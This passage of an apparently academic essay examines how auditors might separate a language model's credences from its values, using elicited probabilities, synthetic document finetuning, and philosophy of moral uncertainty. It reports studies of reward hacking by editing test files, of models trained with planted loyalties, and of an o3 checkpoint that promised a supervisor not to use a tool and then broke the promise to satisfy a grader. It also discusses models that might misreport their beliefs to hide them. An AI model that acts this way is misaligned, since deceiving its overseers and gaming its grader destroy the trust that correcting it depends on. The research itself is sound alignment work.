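Even if that assumption is right, a model that applies its thresholds without error need not give itself away. Its decisions provide only two thresholds, and the observer has two cost ratios to fit to them. A model that triples the odds would have the same thresholds if it considered a miss 18.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring 0.67 times as bad. What the model would decide if it *had* to could help here. A model with accurate reports and a cost ratio of 4 would switch from healthy to ill at a reported 20%, while the model with a ratio of 18.7 would switch at about 14%. Yamin and colleagues' prompt does ask for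 this forced decision, but their fitting step counts the case simply as a deferral. (Noisy decisions contain a little more information, if the observer has the right formula for the noise.)

Yamin and colleagues checked in several ways whether errors in the reports would affect their results:

| Check | Effect on the fitted cost ratios |
|---|---|
| Adding random errors that changed the reports by about 10% on average | At most about 1 to 2.5% |
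| Averaging five reports for each case | Less than 2% |
| Asking for the probability in a prompt that also stated the costs of errors | Typical change in M/F of 0.12 to 0.20 for three models and 0.59 for Llama |

None of these checks would catch the model that triples the odds. Averaging five reports largely cancels independent random errors, but if all five are exaggerated, the average is too. The last check could reveal a model that adjusts its reports to suit the stated costs, for example by exaggerating more when the stated cost of a miss is high, but not a model that distorts its reports equally under both prompts. So the checks show that the estimates are robust to noise, but an undetected threefold exaggeration could still change the inferred cost of a miss from 12 to 4.

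*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proposes tests of whether a reported probability could be a model's real belief. It derives two conditions that hold for a wide range of roughly rational agents, whatever their preferences.

The first condition, *sufficiency*, is that a model's decision should provide no further information about the truth once an observer knows its reported probability. Suppose a model reports 30% for a large group of patients. If those it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than those it diagnoses as healthy, the model must have used information that its report left out. All 16 combinations of model and disease failed a strict statistical test of this condition. The failures were fairly small for most models. Knowing the decision improved predictions of the truth by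 about 5 to 6% on average for DeepSeek and the two versions of GPT-5, but by about 15% for Llama.

The other condition, *monotonicity*, is that as the reported probability of illness rises, the model's decisions should shift towards those that are better if the patient is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this condition. Six were consistent with a weaker version that allows decisions to stay the same, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

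Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both tests is "observationally indistinguishable" from some roughly rational agent that really holds the reported beliefs. They add that this doesn't rule out deliberate misreporting. For example, the model that triples the odds will pass both tests whenever an honest model with the same beliefs and decisions would. Tripling loses no information, since anyone who knows about it can recover the original odds, and it keeps the cases in the same order.

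Assigning the model its costs is a better test. If Smolin and Wilder told the exaggerating model to screen patients with at least a 20% chance of disease, and it acted on its real beliefs, it would screen only those for whom it reported at least 43%. In their experiments, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, used decision thresholds close to the ones in its instructions, which is good evidence that its reports on these questions contain no large constant distortion. However, a model can also pass by writing down an exaggerated probability and comparing that number with 20%. A capable model that wanted to hide its beliefs could do this on purpose.

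When researchers know the true probabilities, they can also check whether a model's decisions are better than its reported probabilities would justify. Sun and colleagues find that training can produce this gap without any intent to deceive. When they rewarded models only for choosing the best action, the models' decisions improved but their reported beliefs did not. Training a model on the results of its decisions may therefore make its reported probabilities a worse guide to what it does.

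An auditor could measure a model's credence in a factual claim, such as that a grader is present, using tasks with assigned costs, and then use that credence to interpret the model's own choices. This would work only if the model had the same credence, and were equally honest about it, when something it cares about is at stake. Moral claims are harder because researchers tested all these methods on questions of fact.

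### Inconsistent choices

An auditor might hope to infer a model's credences from how consistently it chooses, without asking for them. If the model sometimes prefers V's good and sometimes the alternative, perhaps it is unsure about V. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) estimates both an average utility and a variance for each outcome, which makes this reading seem natural.

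They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which each model preferred. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, since models often changed their answers. To summarise the results, they assumed that each time a model considers an outcome, its utility is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model prefers x to y with probability

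Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

The means correspond to effective weights, and the variances measure how much the model's answers vary. Suppose A and B both choose between one unit of V's good, with a mean utility of 8.1, and eight neutral units, with a mean of 8. If σ is 1 for both options, each agent will choose V's good about 53% of the time. If σ is 0.1, each will choose it about 76% of the time. These percentages are the same whether the agent's credence in V is 0.9 or 0.1. A model could be deeply unsure about V and give the same answer every time, because it always multiplies credence by weight in the same way, while a model that is certain of V could still change its answer depending on which option comes first.

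Other researchers describe the same kind of inconsistency differently. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses almost the same formula but fixes σ at 1 for every item, so items can differ only in their means. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) assumes that a model sometimes makes a hard choice by tossing a coin. If it does so 40% of the time and otherwise chooses x nine times out of ten, it will choose x in 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 74% of cases. A model that never tosses a coin but has a milder preference for x could also choose x 74% of the time. Neither description includes a credence in any value.

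A model's inconsistent choices would reveal its credences if it picked one value at random each time, in proportion to its credences, and acted on that value alone. A model with A's credences and weights would then choose V's good over neutral units about 90% of the time when offered up to nine units. A model with B's would choose it about 10% of the time when offered up to 81. An auditor could look for this pattern by varying the number of units offered, since ordinary noise would make the frequency fall gradually as that number rose. The finding that several rankings predict models' choices better than one is compatible with something like this. However, the rankings may not correspond to different moral views, and how often a model uses each one may not match its confidence in it.

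## Changing a model's beliefs to measure what it values

An auditor who can't trust a model's reports of its beliefs could try to change the beliefs instead. Developers can copy a language model and train the copies to differ in one belief. If the copies have known credences in a value and are otherwise the same, the difference in their behaviour shows how much weight the model gives that value.

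Suppose an auditor could set the credence in V to 0.5 in agents A and B′, which make all the same choices. Before the change, both agents would trade one unit of V's good for nine of U's. A gives both values a weight of 9, so after the change each would have an effective weight of 4.5, and A would trade the goods one for one. B′ gives V a weight of 81 and U a weight of 1, so it would trade one unit of V's good for 81 of U's. When the credences are equal, the exchange rate is the ratio of the weights. Dividing the original rate of nine by this ratio gives the agent's original odds on V, which are 9 to 1 for A and 1 to 9 for B′. This test would work without a neutral good and without anyone finding out whether V is right.

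An ordinary signal couldn't separate the two agents this way, because it multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor and so leaves their credences different. If the training only multiplies the odds by some factor, as evidence does, A and B′ will keep making the same choices.

The auditor therefore has to know the model's final credence, not just whether it rose or fell. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether training has given a model a belief is essentially the same problem as checking whether an ordinary model has it. The weights the model places on its goals also have to stay the same, which isn't guaranteed. When Yamin and colleagues gave models better probabilities, the models' apparent costs changed too.

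### Synthetic document finetuning

The most successful method so far for changing a model's factual beliefs is *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF). Researchers describe an imaginary world in which some claim is true. A language model turns the description into thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and company memos. The researchers then train the target model to predict the text of these documents, which is how it originally learned from real ones.

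Wang and colleagues published a version of this method in April 2025. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) later tested how deep the resulting beliefs go by implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

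Most of the beliefs affected what the models did. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Models also mostly kept their beliefs when the researchers told them that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles, or had a second model argue with them for four turns. They gave up the least plausible claims most easily. When the researchers put the same claims in a prompt, models used them but often gave them up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to take up facts stated in the prompt, which worked better than prompting alone, but models still gave up those beliefs more easily than SDF beliefs when challenged.

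Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true. Stricter probes, whose training examples included other implanted claims, identified most of the false implanted claims, missing only some of the most plausible. A probe might identify a false claim even if the model believes it, because invented documents differ from real ones in other ways, such as using more words that express surprise.

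These results are good but don't give an auditor a number for the model's credence. Slocum and colleagues mostly measured the share of answers that were consistent with the false claim, and a model might give such answers whether it was 70% or 99% sure. The share also depends on the question. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models don't have crisp beliefs, only a collection of tendencies that resemble them.

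Implanting one belief can also change others. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model adjusted related beliefs as expected but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model changed the control beliefs less but did not always adjust the related ones.

It is less clear whether SDF can change a model's credence in a moral claim. Slocum and colleagues studied only isolated facts, and say they did not test beliefs about values. One related attempt involved *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Models that learn to do this sometimes start to misbehave in other ways too, which can be partly prevented by telling them during training that such hacks are acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get the same protection from about 56,000 documents that presented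 reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws, but the documents did not protect the model.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

What a grader rewards is a question of fact, so it suits SDF better. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used SDF to measure how strongly models act on their beliefs about graders. They chose three features of Python code that make little difference to whether it works. One was whether the model builds a list with a *list comprehension*, a single compact expression, or a *for-loop*, which adds one item at a time. The others were whether it uses single or double quotation marks, and whether its code catches errors or stops when one occurs.

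The simplest design would teach one copy of a model that the grader prefers comprehensions and another that the grader prefers loops. When Højmark and colleagues tried designs with only one authority, they found a problem they call *belief transfer*. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it about an invented EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Behaviour changed by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described. Similarly, a model that adopted the grader's favourite style might only be trying to serve its users, because it inferred that they prefer that style too.

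To solve this, they added a second authority with the opposite preference. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers loops, and the other copy learns the reverse. The documents state both preferences, so a model whose goal is to please the developer no longer has to guess the developer's preference from the grader's. The authorities were the grader, the developer (OpenAI's leadership), the users of AI coding tools and, as a control, EU law.

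The documents described what each authority wanted but never how AI models behave, because a model might imitate such descriptions. Hu, Wright and colleagues found some evidence of this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Documents that only discussed the tendency of Claude, Anthropic's model, to reward-hack could make a model reward-hack more or less often.

Each copy trained on 9,200 documents, half of them about each authority. Let R₁ be how often the model writes comprehensions when it has learned that the grader prefers them, and R₂ how often it does so when it has learned the reverse. The *log-odds gap* is

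gap = log[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log[R₂ / (1 − R₂)].

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues use log odds because a difference in percentage points can't grow much when a model almost always or almost never uses a feature.

### Models with planted loyalties

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. When asked which authority they served, the models gave the right answer 99%, 82% and 94% of the time, respectively.

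On short Python exercises, the gap correctly identified all three loyalties. For example, the grader-pleasing model wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when it believed the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted loops than when it believed the reverse.

The method did less well with the user-pleasing model, which on average sided slightly with the grader against users on the three other kinds of coding task. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader on all four kinds of task, so training had to overcome that tendency, and the user-pleasing model had learned its loyalty least well of the three. This explanation is reasonable, but the sign of the gap alone would still have misled an auditor about the purpose of the model's training. Comparing the gap before and after training was more reliable,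 because training moved it towards users on every task.

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had rewarded both for passing coding tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On the short exercises, the average shift towards the grader's preferred list style was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward-seeking more strongly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit test files.

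### OpenAI's o3 during training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, to cover both directions for three features and six pairs of authorities, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever authority it was compared with. Gaps between the other authorities changed little. The rise was clear on the short exercises, but the evidence was mixed on some other tasks, including longer programming exercises.

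They also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. Before the test, one copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise and the log-odds gaps these rates imply.

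| Checkpoint | Believes that the grader rewards completion | Believes that the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail the work if it was unfinished, then made the promise and broke it. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one in a second task, where avoiding bad consequences required falsifying a report to a regulator.

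The results are strong evidence that the late checkpoint's beliefs about the grader affected whether it kept its promises. But they come from a single training run, and the documents had other effects too. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke their promises much less often than the model had before SDF. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general.

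### Three explanations for a larger gap

A simple choice model shows what the gap depends on. It is only an illustration, and Højmark and colleagues do not use it. Let c_G be the model's credence that the grader has the preference described in the documents, and w_G the weight the model gives to pleasing the grader. Let c_D and w_D be the same quantities for the developer. An authority without the described preference doesn't care either way. Finally, let b be the model's own preference for comprehensions over loops, and σ the size of the noise in its choices. The advantage of writing a comprehension is then

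b + c_G · w_G − c_D · w_D

for the copy that has learned that the grader prefers comprehensions, and

b − c_G · w_G + c_D · w_D

for the other copy. In the logit formula, the log odds of writing a comprehension are this advantage divided by σ. Subtracting one from the other gives

gap = 2 · (c_G · w_G − c_D · w_D) / σ.

The model's own taste, b, cancels out. So does any general effect of reading thousands of documents about list comprehensions, as long as it is the same in both copies. This is a real advantage of the paired design. But credence and weight still appear only as products, so a larger gap could mean that the model cares more about the grader, believes the documents more firmly or chooses less erratically:

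| | Credence about the grader | Weight of the grader | Credence about the developer | Weight of the developer | Noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Later: cares more about the grader | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Later: believes the documents about the grader more firmly | 0.75 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Later: chooses less erratically | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |

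(Caring less about the developer would also increase the gap.)

In practice, c_G also depends on whether the model thinks a grader is checking its work. Models learned from the documents what graders want, but not how likely a grader is to be present. So an auditor can't use the gap to separate a model's confidence that it is being graded from how much it cares about its score. To do that, the auditor would have to change the model's credence that a grader is present, and know the new value.

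The gap is still a reasonable measure of how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, which is what Højmark and colleagues set out to measure. But a developer who wants to correct the model needs to know which of the three explanations is right.

Noise probably isn't the main explanation for the trend in o3. In the illustration, the log odds for a model's coding style before SDF are b/σ, so less noise should make its stylistic habits more extreme. On the short exercises, where the gap rose clearly, the later checkpoints' habits were only somewhat more extreme for two features and about the same for the third. A large fall in noise would have had a bigger effect, unless the models' own tastes had also weakened. The flat gaps between the other authorities are weaker evidence. Halving the noise would double every gap, but these were so close to zero that doubling them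 would make little difference.

### Whether later checkpoints believed the documents more firmly

To check whether later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better, Højmark and colleagues asked the copies which authority preferred which style. At every checkpoint, the copies named the grader's preference correctly almost every time. They also recalled the rival authority's preference at a high rate that did not change systematically during training. So the early checkpoint had learned what the documents said.

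But a recall test doesn't measure credence. A model that is 60% sure that the grader prefers comprehensions and one that is 99% sure will both give the right answer. If credence rose from 0.6 to 0.99 during training, the grader's effective weight would rise by 65% without any change in recall. Asking for a numerical probability, or for decisions with assigned costs like those that Smolin and Wilder used, could reveal the difference.

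Højmark and colleagues also asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents seemed, on a scale from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's average ratings were about 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, and the drop was similar for all four authorities. The ratings therefore give no sign that the late checkpoint found the documents about the grader more convincing. The researchers call this weak evidence because a model's rating of a document in its prompt may not reflect what it learns from such documents in training.

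The most plausible version of the belief explanation is that the later model thought about the documents more often. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) write that one of the biggest obstacles to using SDF is that a model can answer questions about an implanted fact correctly and then ignore the fact while working on a task. If a model never thinks of a fact, the fact affects its choices no more than if the model gave it no credence.

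On ten of the 14 sets of tasks, Højmark and colleagues sorted answers by how long the model had reasoned. Among the fifth with the longest reasoning, about 1% of the early checkpoint's answers mentioned the authorities' preferences, compared with 11% of the late checkpoint's. The late checkpoint also had a larger gap than the early one among answers with reasoning of similar length. Longer reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain why the late checkpoint used the documents more.

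To control for how often the models thought about the documents, the researchers repeated the comparison using only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. For each of the grader's rivals, they calculated a probability of at least 99.7% that the average gap had still grown, so differences in recall alone are unlikely to explain the trend. However, on each of those ten sets of tasks, no more than 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers met the recall condition, so the comparison relies on few and perhaps unusual cases.

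There is a further problem with describing the result as siding with the grader *against* the developer. On the four main sets of tasks, the o3 checkpoints reasoned almost exclusively about the grader's preferences and hardly ever mentioned what users or the leadership wanted, or what EU law required. In many cases, a model may have followed the grader because it thought of no other preference. The gap would then reflect only the grader's effective weight and show little about what the model would do if it noticed a conflict. The transcript about the broken promise is better evidence of that, because the model recalled both preferences. However, a model may also think about the grader more because it cares about the grader more.

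Højmark and colleagues also tried an easier method, stating the two preferences in the prompt. It correctly identified models that they had instructed to favour one authority. But when they compared the early and late o3 checkpoints this way, the gap in favour of the grader did not grow, and in many comparisons it shrank. One reason may be that a capable model can recognise a stated conflict as a test. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions in prompts, which would reduce its gap whatever it valued.

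### Side effects of the training

An auditor who uses SDF tests a modified model to learn about the original. Højmark and colleagues assume that the documents change only the intended beliefs, but they did not broadly compare models before and after SDF on unrelated tasks. Højmark and Scheurer report that SDF can damage a model's general abilities, and that gpt-oss-120b ended 2% to 10% of its responses in gibberish.

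There is also direct evidence that SDF weakened the planted loyalties. Before SDF, the three loyal versions of gpt-oss-120b chose the action their authority wanted in 67% to 72% of test cases, compared with 37% to 46% afterwards. Each still favoured its own authority about three times as often as either of the others. In the choice model, this means SDF either reduced the weight on that authority or made the choices noisier, so it changed more than beliefs. This matters less for comparing checkpoints if SDF affects them all equally, but it makes the absolute size of a gap hard to interpret.

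Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked. If an auditor found no gap in a new model, the model might not care about the grader, or the documents might not have changed its beliefs. The model's own idea of a grader might also differ from the one in the documents. Most of the tasks were short. The list of authorities was also incomplete, so something else, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models, could have mattered more than the grader. Højmark and colleagues are also unsure whether SDF will work on more capable models, which might detect the change to their beliefs and hide their normal behaviour.

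### Loyalty and recall

An auditor could solve the problem by measuring the new credence and dividing it out, but only if what a model values doesn't affect what it reports believing. One of the checks by Højmark and colleagues suggests that it does. They taught the leadership-pleasing model that EU law prefers comprehensions and that OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. The model recalled the leadership's preference almost every time but gave the right answer about EU law only 27% of the time.

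They ran the test again to see what was going wrong, and got these answers about EU law:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 31% |
| Swapped the two authorities' preferences | 33% |
| Recalled both preferences, then answered to please the leadership | 18% |
| Described only the leadership's preference | 11% |
| Recalled both preferences, then chose the wrong style on its merits | 5% |
| No clear answer, or something else | 2% |

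The documents about EU law were not at fault. When the researchers trained the same leadership-pleasing model on those documents alone, it answered correctly 100% of the time. The same thing happened with two other models that had poor recall of a rival authority. The grader-pleasing model's recall of the leadership's preference rose from 53% to 100%, and the gpt-oss-120b reward hacker's recall of users' preference rose from 71% to 99%. (The reward hacker also failed to give a usable answer to 24% of the questions in this last test. It often tried to search files or the web for the answer, although it had access to neither.)

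Each of the three loyal models remembered its own authority's preference best. Højmark and colleagues remark that one could almost tell what a model was trying to achieve from its pattern of recall. That might help an auditor identify a loyalty, but it makes recall less suitable as an independent measure of belief. Suppose the leadership-pleasing model had a credence of 0.9 that EU law prefers comprehensions and gave EU law a weight of 1. Its effective weight would be 0.9. An auditor who treated the 27% recall rate as a credence would calculate a weight of 0.9/0.27, or about 3.3, which is more than three times the weight the model actually gave EU law.

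Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the beliefs and that their loyalties distorted the answers. The 18% of answers that recalled both preferences and then tried to please the leadership fit this conclusion well. The 33% that swapped the preferences are harder to interpret. The model may have known what EU law favoured and answered wrongly, or its loyalty may have stopped it from forming a firm belief. In the second case, weight would affect credence, and an auditor could not change one without changing the other. Teaching a belief without a rival restores recall, but it also produces a different copy of the model, whose credence may differ from the credence behind the choices the auditor observed.

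## Whether there is a difference when all choices agree

The methods described so far treat A's credence of 0.9 in V and B′'s credence of 0.1 as facts that a good enough test could uncover. But A and B′ make all the same choices, so 0.9 × 9 and 0.1 × 81 may be only two ways of writing 8.1. That depends on what a credence is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Three computer programs could make identical choices. The first stores A's credences and utilities and multiplies them when it decides. The second does the same with those of B′. The third, P, stores only the products.

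| Stored number | A | B′ | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in V | 0.9 | 0.1 | none |
| Credence in U | 0.1 | 0.9 | none |
| V's good, if V is right | 9 | 81 | 8.1 |
| U's good, if U is right | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Neutral good, if V is right | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Neutral good, if U is right | 1 | 1/9 | 0.1 |

P can even learn from a signal, by multiplying each product by the signal's probability in the relevant state. After a signal that is nine times as likely if U is right as if V is right, P values V's good and U's good equally and would trade a unit of either for 4.5 neutral units, just like A and B′.

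### Certitude, importance and robustness

In *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002), the philosopher Michael Smith distinguishes three ways moral judgements vary. *Certitude* is how confident someone is in the judgement. *Importance* is how much value they place on the thing judged. *Robustness* is how well their confidence holds up against new information. A zoologist who has studied fish for decades and a teenager who has just watched a documentary may both be 60% confident that eating fish is wrong, but a new argument will probably change the teenager's confidence more.

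Certitude and importance are Smith's terms for credence and weight. Smith uses them to argue against *non-cognitivism*, the view that a moral judgement is more like a desire than a belief. A desire has a strength, which may be more or less stable. Stability can represent robustness, but strength must then represent both certitude and importance. If an agent's judgement about V were only a desire, its strength would be 8.1 in both A and B′, and nothing else would distinguish them.

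Smith considers whether non-cognitivists could find more structure in second-order desires. Valuing honesty might mean desiring to desire it, with certitude being the strength of the higher desire and importance the strength of the desire it aims at. But the two roles could equally be swapped. The proposal also misdescribes motivation. A desire that someone merely wishes she had doesn't motivate her, so the stronger second-order desire would always determine what she does. In real life, great confidence that something matters a little sometimes outweighs faint confidence that something else matters a lot, and sometimes the reverse is true.

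Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, replies that a non-cognitivist can combine desires with ordinary beliefs. Suppose Lenman desires to do whatever a cleverer and fully informed version of himself would want him to do. The certitude of his judgement about an action is his confidence that this improved self would want it, and the judgement's importance is how strongly the improved self would want it. He is quite sure that his improved self would want him to stop smoking, but he has no idea whether it would want him to marry. Because he desires to do what his improved self would want, both certitude and importance affect his motivation, and either can outweigh the other. How much he cares about doing what his improved self would want is a third quantity, and if he cares too little, he suffers from weakness of will.

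Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, gives a similar answer using an ideal advisor. He explains that adding beliefs does not turn the view into cognitivism, on which moral judgements are beliefs, because people disagree about what makes an advisor ideal. One person may want an advisor who knows all the facts, while another insists on altruism or obedience to God. So there is no particular belief that everyone who calls an action good must share.

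Both replies work for judgements that depend on what the advisor would say, but they work less well for doubt about which advisor to trust. Doubt between V and U is of this second kind if they are rival basic views of what is good. Ridge acknowledges that his account doesn't obviously cover confidence in one's own conception of the good. He considers this a small loss, because ordinary people may not understand what it would mean to be more or less sure of, say, a concept of goodness based on God's commands. But people do seem to doubt, for example, whether welfare is all that matters, and A is supposed to have this kind of doubt.

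Lenman adds that someone's confidence in an advisor can partly be her confidence that the advisor would approve of being followed, or that other advisors she respects would agree. But two advisors who disagree with each other may each approve of being followed. It is then hard to see how this test could make her 90% confident in one and 10% in the other.

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that any version of non-cognitivism with a chance of solving the older Frege–Geach problem can solve Smith's too. The Frege–Geach problem concerns sentences such as "If lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong." Someone who says this need not disapprove of lying, so the words "lying is wrong" can't simply express disapproval. Non-cognitivists have tried to solve this by giving moral judgements more internal structure. On Mark Schroeder's theory, for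 example, judging that lying is wrong means being *for* blaming people who lie. Certitude could then be how strongly someone is for the blame, and importance could be how severe the blame is.

This approach could cover fundamental doubt, which Ridge's and Lenman's do not clearly cover. But it depends on a solution to the Frege–Geach problem, and philosophers have not agreed on one. To count as credence, being for something would also have to obey the laws of probability, so that becoming more confident in V meant becoming less confident in U. *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, a later reply to Smith, looks for the missing feature in mixed feelings. It introduces them with Spinoza's comparison between doubt and being torn between two emotions. However, V and U pull A and B′ with the same strengths, so ambivalence would have to involve more than opposing pulls to distinguish A from B′.

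Cognitivists don't have this difficulty. In *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that someone's degree of belief in a moral claim can vary independently of the importance she ascribes to an action. A cognitivist can therefore say that A and B′ believe different things about V, and so can a non-cognitivist if one of the replies succeeds. Only the simple desire view implies that every agent is like P. Smith's argument is a good reason to reject that view as an account of people, who can say that they doubt a moral claim but think it would matter enormously if it were true. But the argument doesn't show that everything that chooses like A has both a credence and a weight.

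### Comparing the stakes of two theories

Even if A and B′ have beliefs about V and U, it is unclear what makes V's weight 81 times U's. Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about intertheoretic comparisons*, gives an example from population ethics. Total utilitarianism gives a reason to create happy people because they add to total welfare, while a person-affecting view concerns benefits to particular people. Someone unsure between them may need to know whether the utilitarian reason to create new people is stronger than the person-affecting reason to help an existing person, but neither theory includes a way to compare the two.

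In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues defend the view that there can be facts about how the stakes compare between moral theories, because different theories can measure value on a common scale. Two theories might then rank every option the same way and still differ in how much is at stake. Suppose two sisters used to think that animal welfare counts for a tenth as much as human welfare, and both now think it counts equally. Anna changed her view by raising animals to the level where she used to put humans, and Beth by lowering humans to the level where she used to put animals. If each is certain of her new theory, they will agree about every choice. But Anna thinks ten times as much is at stake, so if both became equally unsure and weighed their theories against the same rival, Anna's theory would influence her choices more than Beth's would influence hers.

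If such comparisons are facts, A and B′ can differ in what they take to be at stake as well as in their confidence. An auditor who knew the stakes could work out the credences. If V's stakes were equal to U's, for example, dividing the effective weights of 8.1 and 0.9 by the same number would give odds of 9 to 1 on V. But V, like the sisters' theory, may come in versions that have different stakes and recommend the same acts, so the auditor would first have to find out which version the agent believed.

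Riedener's constructivism works in the opposite direction. On his account, comparisons of stakes are the result of ideal deliberation about what to do when one is uncertain. They do not exist independently of that deliberation. Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, proves a theorem that shows how this could work. An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. The theorem makes three assumptions:

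- Each axiology ranks gambles in a way that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for expected utility.
- The overall ranking, which takes account of the uncertainty between axiologies, satisfies these axioms too.
- The overall ranking respects a Pareto condition. Roughly, if every axiology in play considers one option at least as good as another, and some axiology considers it better, then it is better overall.

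The axioms give each axiology i a value function gᵢ, but its unit is arbitrary. Adding the Pareto condition makes the overall value of an option a weighted sum, Σᵢ aᵢ · gᵢ, where aᵢ is the influence of axiology i. To turn influence into stakes, one has to divide by the credence cᵢ:

Σᵢ aᵢ · gᵢ = Σᵢ cᵢ · (aᵢ / cᵢ) · gᵢ.

Suppose a person's preferences on reflection give V an influence of 9 and U an influence of 1 in the chosen units. If she is 90% sure of V, the stakes are 9/0.9 = 10 for V and 1/0.1 = 10 for U. If she is only 10% sure of V, the stakes are 9/0.1 = 90 for V and 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 for U, a ratio of 81 to 1. Her preferences are the same in both cases, so they can determine the stakes only if something else fixes her credences.

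Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, accepts that facts about probability, like facts about value, need an explanation. Evidence could provide one, since the arguments someone has heard may support a particular credence in V. That would be enough to work out what she ought to do, but it would not show what A or B′ actually believes, because either may have misjudged the arguments. On Riedener's account, the whole difference in stakes between A and B′ therefore depends on a difference in their credences. P has influence numbers but no credences to divide them by, so it provides no comparison of stakes.

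### The best explanation of behaviour

*Interpretationists* hold that an agent's beliefs and desires are the ones attributed to it by the best rational explanation of its whole pattern of behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that such a view does not require beliefs to correspond to any particular internal states.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of this view, on which an entity has mental states if attributing them allows efficient, accurate and reliable predictions that lower-level descriptions do not. They compare mental states to a "glider" in the Game of Life, a computer simulation made of cells that switch on and off. A glider is a shape that travels across the grid, although the grid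 contains only cells. They argue that if Dennett's view is true, the characters that language models play in conversation plausibly have minds, but they leave open whether it is true.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who wrote in 2025 about what ChatGPT wants, think the difference is real. In their view, beliefs and desires, like tectonic plates, are real because the best theory of the subject includes them. They also treat each conversation as a separate agent, so the same model could have different beliefs in different conversations.

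If choices are the only evidence, an interpretationist has to attribute the same credence to A, B′ and P, whatever numbers they store. That credence depends on what makes an explanation good. Keeling and Street discuss two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which each acts out a character. Attributing beliefs to the characters helps predict the game, but an explanation with only the players' two minds is simpler and more robust than one with four. So they conclude that the characters have no minds of their own.

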